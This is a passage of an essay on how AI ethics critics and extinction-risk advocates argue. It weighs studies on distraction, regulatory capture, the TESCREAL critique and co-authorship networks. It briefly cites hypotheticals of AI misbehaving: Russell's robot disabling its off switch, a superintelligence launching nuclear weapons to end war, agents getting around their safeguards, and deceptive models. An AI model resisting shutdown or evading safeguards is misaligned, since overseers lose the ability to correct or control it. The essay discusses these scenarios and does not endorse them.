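Researchers can partly test whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

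In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Across the studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

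The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, possibly due to chance, in the third. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

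One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the result is consistent with a true drop of up to about 0.2 points but not one of 0.4. If frightening headlines do make readers care less about present harms, the effect is probably small.

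Hoes doesn't seem biased towards the safety community. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post defending concern about extinction, criticizes her for calling it "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

But the experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines once, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one subject can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

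Extinction may not hold people's attention well anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction campaigns haven't produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation, which got far more attention than earlier warnings.

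### Laws and grants

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, think speculation about it gets in the way of regulating existing harms. They show that the idea of existential risk has reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes.

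This is good evidence of influence, but to establish distraction, someone would have to find a rule on discrimination or surveillance that failed because lawmakers were busy with extinction. What happened in California suggests otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but within about a month he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. The EU addressed both kinds of concern in one law, the AI Act, which bans social scoring, restricts police use of face recognition and sets duties for the companies that make the most powerful models.

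*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The article also describes a complaint from poorer countries, where online misinformation has already harmed people. The complaint is that fear for the future leads rich countries to invest more in digital technology while they ignore the people harmed by that investment.

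The evidence on grants is thin. In November 2023, five months after the *Nature* editorial, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest, much of it for the kind of work ethics critics do. Nobody knows what they would have pledged without the extinction statement. Alarm about AI in general may have helped both camps raise money.

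### Fear as advertising

Bender and Hanna open their book *The AI Con* (2025) with a 2023 Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bender explained in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* why she and Hanna think this was the wrong question. She said that enthusiasts and "doomers", who warn that AI could kill everyone, both believe AI is imminent, inevitable and immensely powerful, and disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad.

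Hanna added that they are often the same people, and cited the lead author of *AI 2027*, who she said works at OpenAI. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly.

The description fits a chief executive who warns of extinction and keeps building AI, but it fits badly when the person giving the warning wants to halt the work. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). They don't think the technology is inevitable, and Sanders has no AI product to sell. Yet four months earlier, Bender and Hanna had treated him as another case of "doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

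The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that fear might be good for business. A company needn't worry about scaring off customers, he wrote, "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises" (quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*). Richard Seymour made a similar argument in *Jacobin* on 16 September 2026, using the historian of technology Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and also adds to it.

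Seymour argues that sincere fear of AI can still bring in money, because people who think AI is deadly conclude that they had better build it before someone worse does. His headline calls doomsaying a sales pitch, and on X a few days earlier he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. OpenAI's history supports his argument. The company was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of what Google's DeepMind might do, and Elon Musk, an early funder, said that AI, unlike climate change, could make humanity extinct. This is probably the best evidence for the advertising charge, but Musk was paying to prevent a disaster he seems to have believed in, so it is poor evidence that he or anyone else made the disaster up.

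It is harder to show that fear attracts ordinary investors. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction spread, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Investors saw that millions of people were using it, and it made other people worry about what would come next.

Philip Ball thinks the problem extends beyond any one company's marketing. In *Prospect* in October 2026, he argued that Silicon Valley has spent years spreading a myth of men so clever that nobody else can understand their inventions, and now seems to believe it. He calls the result "narrative capture". A BBC presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton said that a risk of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

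Ball is right that a researcher's job title doesn't make him an expert on how humanity might die. But some journalists have been sceptical. On PBS NewsHour that September, the presenter raised the suspicion that people in the industry sound the alarm to serve their own interests. Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the numbers. Anyone who thinks 10 percent is far too high, though, has to explain which step in the argument fails, as LeCun and Marcus at least try to do.

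The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. It would be absurd for Ford to keep selling the trucks, but a regulator who read the announcement would inspect them rather than dismiss the warning as marketing.

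The charge that warnings advertise the product also applies to warnings that critics believe. Techdirt cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who pointed out that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch, since advertisers want a platform that can change people's minds. Similarly, anyone who warns that face recognition can find a protester in a crowd is also telling the police that the product works. Critics of surveillance are right to keep giving the warning anyway.

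Some critics say that exaggerated claims about AI are themselves harmful. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that they have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready, and Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, partly blames such hype for the Pentagon's aggressive treatment of Anthropic. Other opponents of the industry are tired of hearing claims about AI dismissed as hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that calling everything hype is "dangerously inadequate" when governments are already using AI to help revoke visas. Leigh Phillips, replying to Seymour in *Jacobin* the next day, pointed out that the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf was real.

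### Two opposite kinds of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues think it is widespread in AI (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Critics who say that extinction talk helps AI companies capture regulation disagree about what the companies want.

Gebru thinks AI CEOs want to avoid binding law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". The maker of an ordinary product is liable for its defects, but if governments see a chatbot as a mysterious new power, they may ask its maker how to control it. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is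 AI Company CEOs*, reported that Donald Trump and the heads or founders of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days before the interview.

LeCun thinks the companies want strict laws because these would hurt their competitors. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used Claude, he told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." According to Fortune, he was accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get rid of open models, which anyone can download and run. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away open models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

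Strict rules can favour big companies. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 percent. But SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly all start-ups.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed that bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The companies have since taken their disagreement into elections. According to a summary of an Ezra Klein Show episode, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helps fund a political group that has attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, while Anthropic funds a rival group that is friendlier to regulation.

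This record fits Gebru's version better than LeCun's, because most of the largest companies fought a bill that he would have expected them to welcome. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a much milder state bill, saying the matter belonged in Washington. A cynic would expect that from a company that likes to discuss regulation but doesn't want any. Gebru's version doesn't fit completely, though, because the bill came out of the fear of catastrophe and would have made AI companies liable. That is the kind of law she wants and says extinction talk helps companies avoid.

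Some people on the left see existential risk as another reason to challenge the AI industry. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and activist jailed after protesting against AI, told Democracy Now! that the technology is fuelling surveillance and suicides and its makers are also risking "all of humanity".

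### Why critics don't say this about killer robots

Critics could bring the same three charges against warnings about autonomous weapons. In 2015 those weapons had hardly any victims, so attention to them might have distracted people from the bombs armies were already dropping. Many people who signed that year's open letter had financial stakes in AI. Warnings about danger should also help sell weapons more than they help sell chatbots, since armies buy weapons to kill people.

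Few critics have made these charges. Heffernan did complain about the signatories' fortunes, but she didn't conclude that the weapons were imaginary.

The critics say extinction talk distracts from military AI, among other things. On KQED, Hanna listed automated targeting in Gaza among harms "happening in the here and now", alongside deepfake pornography. In *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, a Tech Won't Save Us interview about the hype of 2023, Gebru discussed technology's part in Israel's campaign. Complaints about targeting software also avoid Bender's objection to sentences in which AI acts by itself, because they name the army that uses the software and the company that sold it.

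This is a reasonable answer for the systems used in Gaza, but it doesn't explain why critics took the weapons seriously before there were any victims. Jascha Bareis, who led the review of 81 papers, also co-edited the book that in 2025 described fully autonomous weapons as largely "a conceptual possibility". He evidently thinks some speculative risks are worth studying at book length, while others get in the way of regulation. He may well be right, but he needs some basis for the distinction other than speculativeness, since both kinds of risk are speculative.

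Critics make the distraction charge against more than stories about rogue machines. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker made it against warnings that people would use AI to build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In each case, critics seem to decide first which danger is believable and then describe attention to the other as a distraction. The charge doesn't explain why they disbelieve extinction talk, though it may explain why they are so angry about it.

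## Does the line follow camp identity?

AI ethics critics may disbelieve warnings of extinction because of who gives them. They and safety researchers have insulted each other for years, and a critic who agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about anything might have to justify it to her friends. If loyalty to a camp decides what critics believe, they would accept a frightening claim from an ally and dismiss the same claim from a safety researcher.

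### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists convince the public that there is a boundary, and what they gain by it. In what he called boundary-work, scientists pick out qualities of science that make it look better than some rival. If the public accepts the contrast, the scientists get the money, jobs and authority instead of the rival.

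One of his examples is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more support for research. The Church stood in his way because it had great influence over education. So did the engineers, because they had built railways and steam engines without much help from scientists, and many people concluded that the country didn't need scientists.

Tyndall described science as useful and tested against observable facts when he argued against the clergy. He even encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and people would compare its death rates before and after. When his rivals were engineers, he described science as theoretical, a search for hidden causes that was worth doing even if it had no use. He chose whichever description excluded the rival he was facing, but Gieryn doesn't think he was lying,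 since science is both practical and theoretical.

People who do boundary-work may also be right. Gieryn describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on people's skulls. The anatomists had reputations and careers to protect, but they also had good reasons to exclude George Combe, the leading phrenologist. Combe compared himself to Galileo, but when a philosopher measured brains and found the opposite of what he had predicted, Combe replied that phrenology was only an "estimative" science.

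### "Doomers" and "deniers"

Calling a claim "science fiction" places it outside science, which denies the person making it the standing to advise a parliament as a scientist. Calling it "hype" treats it as an advertisement. Calling the person a "doomer" shifts attention from their argument to their temperament.

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, uses most of these methods at once in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and "intellectual charlatanism". He says that in many stories about superintelligence you could replace that word with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He concludes that speculative AI is "utterly frivolous but not harmless".

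Grba gives arguments as well as labels. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects that forecasts of superintelligence have no past cases to draw on. He also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but instrumental convergence doesn't require domination to be the ultimate purpose. He accepts the first half of Stuart Russell's story, because he thinks people are already handing tasks to flawed AI systems as recklessly as the engineers in Russell's warnings.

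People who take extinction seriously have their own labels for people who doubt the risk. Futrelle wrote about "AI risk deniers", Newton about "AI denialism", and Field compared doubters to climate skeptics. "Denier" implies that nearly all experts agree, which is true of climate change but not of AI. In Field's own survey, 43 percent of respondents thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. The word is fairer for someone who insists that nothing really happened to Hugging Face. "Near-termist" suggests a person who can't see past today's problems, so it fits poorly for people who campaigned for years against weapons that hardly existed.

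Some engineers draw another boundary, between technical work and everything else. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this as the "scoping argument", the complaint that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a machine learning system.

Both camps change their standards, much as Tyndall did. Critics ask for documented victims when the subject is AI takeover, but not when they worry about chatbots in nuclear forces. Some defenders of AI safety present it as precise engineering when they compare it with AI ethics, but when a skeptic asks exactly how everyone would die, they may reply that nobody can predict what something so much smarter than people would do.

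### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have given the most ambitious account of where warnings of extinction come from. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they think belong together. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, which AI ethics critics were already attacking. The first five are:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living far longer.
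- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism: people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres. They argue that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They say that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain common among those building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. On this view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed up its development hold closely related beliefs. Torres has written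 that the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists are "more or less identical".

The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres object to calling a system "safe" when nobody has defined its uses. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows roughly what will cross it, but nobody can list everything people might ask of a machine meant for every purpose, so nobody can test it the same way. Many safety researchers would agree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and thinks nobody should build such a machine with current methods.

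Torres focuses more directly on the meaning of "existential risk". In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), they distinguish human extinction from the loss of humanity's "longterm potential". For some longtermists, that potential includes colonising the universe and creating up to 10⁵⁸ happy digital people. Torres sees no reason to care about losing this future, because they find it unattractive and think pursuing it would hurt most people alive today.

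Which lives are counted makes a great difference to what people should do. Suppose one catastrophe kills 99 percent of the world's eight billion people and another kills everyone. The second causes 80 million more deaths. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) holds what the paper calls an "equivalence view", on which those deaths are the whole difference. A longtermist may also count everyone who would otherwise have lived. With 10⁵⁸ possible lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth 10⁴⁰ lives on average. Torres fears that such arithmetic could justify almost any sacrifice of people alive now.

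Torres agrees that plain extinction would be terrible but sees no plausible account of how AI could cause it. They object to stories about mosquito-like robots and artificial bacteria, and say that if a superintelligence can do things no human could understand, "anything goes" and there is nothing meaningful to discuss. Two years later, Torres called *AI 2027*, which does give a detailed account, "mostly sci-fi speculation", correctly pointing out that each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. Safety researchers therefore face an objection whether they leave out the details or supply them. It would be fairer to ask how likely each step is, as Carlsmith did.

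### Can a claim's origin count against it?

Ozy Brennan defends the seven movements in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. But Brennan concedes that the acronym captures something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives, but both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in voting.

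Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who shares one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become immortal or live in a computer. Brennan also thinks "the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about factual matters" and has little to do with the value of future people. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, while others may worry more about the climate.

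Arithmetic supports Brennan. If Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years is right, the expected number of deaths is more than 800 million, all among people alive today or born in the next few years. Someone who rejects longtermism completely could still find that frightening. Torres's objection to the 10⁵⁸ digital people matters only if the danger is so unlikely that present lives alone wouldn't justify much effort.

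A claim can also be true despite an ugly history. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers who study discrimination use constantly. They would be wrong to give it up because of him. Similarly, the audience's views on eugenics don't affect whether Russell's example of the robot that disables its off switch is sound.

A claim's origins do matter when it depends on someone's word. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment, which nobody can repeat the way they could repeat a measurement. So it is reasonable to ask which community he belongs to, whether it would have welcomed people who disagreed, and who shaped his sense of what is likely. The answers may be a reason to give his number less weight, but they can't show that the true number is close to zero.

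### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including the one where *Stochastic Parrots* appeared. They searched these for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms (2,874 papers), "pure ethics" if only ethics terms (2,959), and mixed if both (609).

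They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of the links they counted, 83.1 percent joined people in the same field. If authors in groups of this size chose their co-authors at random, the share would be about half.

The figure probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within their field. The three percentages are exactly consistent if everyone in the links counted was classified as either a safety author or an ethics author. But 51 percent of the people in the network had published on both subjects. So the calculation apparently either leaves out the people most likely to connect the two fields or assigns each of them to one field.

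The method also creates some of the separation between the camps. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper helps to classify both as "safety authors", and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety authors mostly work with each other. Specialists also tend to write with people who share their specialty, so a shortage of joint papers doesn't show that either camp dismisses the other's concerns as science fiction.

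A few well-connected researchers link the two fields. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58.0 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people. They take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some academics have a great many co-authors.

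More tellingly, only 16.9 percent of pairs from opposite fields could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. This modest gap may help explain why bad arguments survive on both sides, since authors who write only with like-minded people seldom have to defend an assumption to a colleague who rejects it. The study doesn't measure what anyone believes about extinction, though, and it leaves out the books, podcasts and blog posts where some of the best-known people in the dispute mainly argue.

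### Money and membership

Critics also point to the safety community's money and membership. Grba writes that technology entrepreneurs have amply supported existential risk research and effective altruism. Citing a 2021 paper by Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, he says most scholars of existential risk are white men from rich Western countries who work at wealthy universities and foundations. He also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024, and a racist email that Nick Bostrom sent as a student in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. Grba took these points from other people's work and didn't study the community's finances himself.

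Funding can make agreement among experts look more impressive than it is. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 philosophers think AI will destroy humanity, and a worried billionaire founds an institute and hires all 50. Everyone at the institute will agree, but their agreement won't reflect any new knowledge about AI. The same thing happens when a foundation focused on discrimination pays for research on it. In either case, the number of researchers who hold a view is weak evidence for it, and readers have to look at the arguments.

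Some of the safety community's ideas give critics of surveillance a better reason for distrust. Bostrom has described a world in which any small group might invent something that could destroy civilisation. One remedy he considered, in Grba's account, was to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them all and "freedom officers" could send drones or police to stop an attack. For someone who has spent years studying Xinjiang, such surveillance is close to the worst thing an AI system could do. She may suspect that people who believe in the danger will accept the remedy. But she could reject the tags and still accept the warning, because a terrible remedy doesn't make the danger less likely.

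### When the messenger changes

Torres is close to a natural experiment, because they used to be a longtermist. Futurism quoted a passage, apparently from that period, in which Torres imagined programming a superintelligence to bring about world peace. It launched every nuclear weapon on Earth, because there can be no war without people. Torres later decided that longtermism was dangerous, and later still that AI was unlikely to kill everyone. This is roughly what we would expect if the risks people accept depend on which camp they belong to.

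But the timing fits less well. Judging by the articles Brennan quotes, Torres was already attacking longtermists in 2021. In 2023 they wrote that they had found the arguments for extinction "somewhat convincing" until fairly recently, so they seem to have remained partly persuaded for some time after the quarrel began. They said they changed their mind because there was no account of how AI would kill everyone. Nor had Torres rejected frightening forecasts in general, since they wrote in 2021 that a global catastrophe was almost certain if technology kept developing at its current rate.

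Critics have also rejected these warnings when they came from people outside the TESCREAL movements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were respected computer scientists long before they warned of extinction, and neither had made his name in those movements. If critics judged mainly by the messenger, they should have hesitated to dismiss these two, but Torres wrote that it was "unfortunate" that both had joined the "AI doomer" bandwagon. Bender and Hanna likewise dismissed Bernie Sanders, whose views on corporate power are close to the critics' own. In these cases, critics seem to have judged the messenger by the claim.

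Critics don't always reject a claim because they distrust the person making it. They didn't dismiss Amodei's warning about surveillance. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute made much the same complaint about the attack on Hugging Face, and people from both sides of the dispute over extinction risk signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

Bender and Hanna's jokes about Google DeepMind's search for deceptive models are harder to interpret. If they would take Margaret Mitchell's warning about agents more seriously than Google's, it might be because of who she is or because she refuses to attribute intentions to the machine.

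### Two petitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) counted hundreds of public figures, including the rapper will.i.am. The institute later reported more than 65,000 signatures in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

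Bannon and Rice agree about very little, so people's politics don't determine whether they will support such a ban. But the statement is a poor test of AI ethics critics, because most of its famous signatories have never taken part in the academic dispute. It also asks for a policy that someone could support out of fear for jobs or democracy, without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, while rejecting the usual argument for it. But a critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may not want to sign a statement that treats it as something companies could build.

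The November 2026 statement against Anthropic more clearly drew support from both sides of the divide. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement three years earlier, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. Pinker signed even though he thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous and the Center is one of the organisations best known for warning about them.

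Pinker didn't have to change his mind about extinction to sign the statement. A common opponent makes this sort of agreement easy. People who fear superintelligence can call Anthropic reckless, people who don't can call it hypocritical, and accelerationists may dislike its support for regulation. Still, Pinker probably wouldn't have signed if he judged statements mainly by who organised them.

### Experiments with invented experts

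Psychologists can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it by attributing the same argument to different people. No experiment seems to have tested AI ethics critics this way with warnings of AI takeover. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not who gave the warning. Field gave people texts that differed in both author and content, so any difference in responses could have come from either.

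Research on other risks suggests that people's views can depend a good deal on who is making the argument. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies cultural cognition, people's tendency to believe what fits their group's values. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), he and his colleagues gave Americans arguments for and against requiring schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants saw the arguments attributed to invented experts whose photographs and publications hinted at their values. Participants disagreed most when the experts took the sides their apparent values suggested, and much less when the experts swapped sides.

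A conclusion can also affect how people judge the person who reached it. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described invented scientists who had written about climate change, nuclear waste or handguns. Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. Similarly, Hinton's standing with some critics fell once he began to warn of extinction.

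Kahan's participants were members of the public. Specialists who have studied a subject for years might rely less on such cues, though knowledge isn't a reliable protection. In 2012 Kahan and other colleagues found that Americans who knew the most science and mathematics were also the most divided over climate change.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing AI ethics researchers a paragraph about agents that get around their safeguards, attributed to Margaret Mitchell for half of them and to Yudkowsky for the other half. The test would need about 190 replies to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 70 percent agreement. Roytburg and Miller's network contains 1,003 people who publish only on ethics. If they replied at the same rate as the people Field emailed, about one in ten, the test would get roughly 100 replies. Its organizers would then have to follow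 up with people who hadn't replied or settle for detecting only a larger effect.
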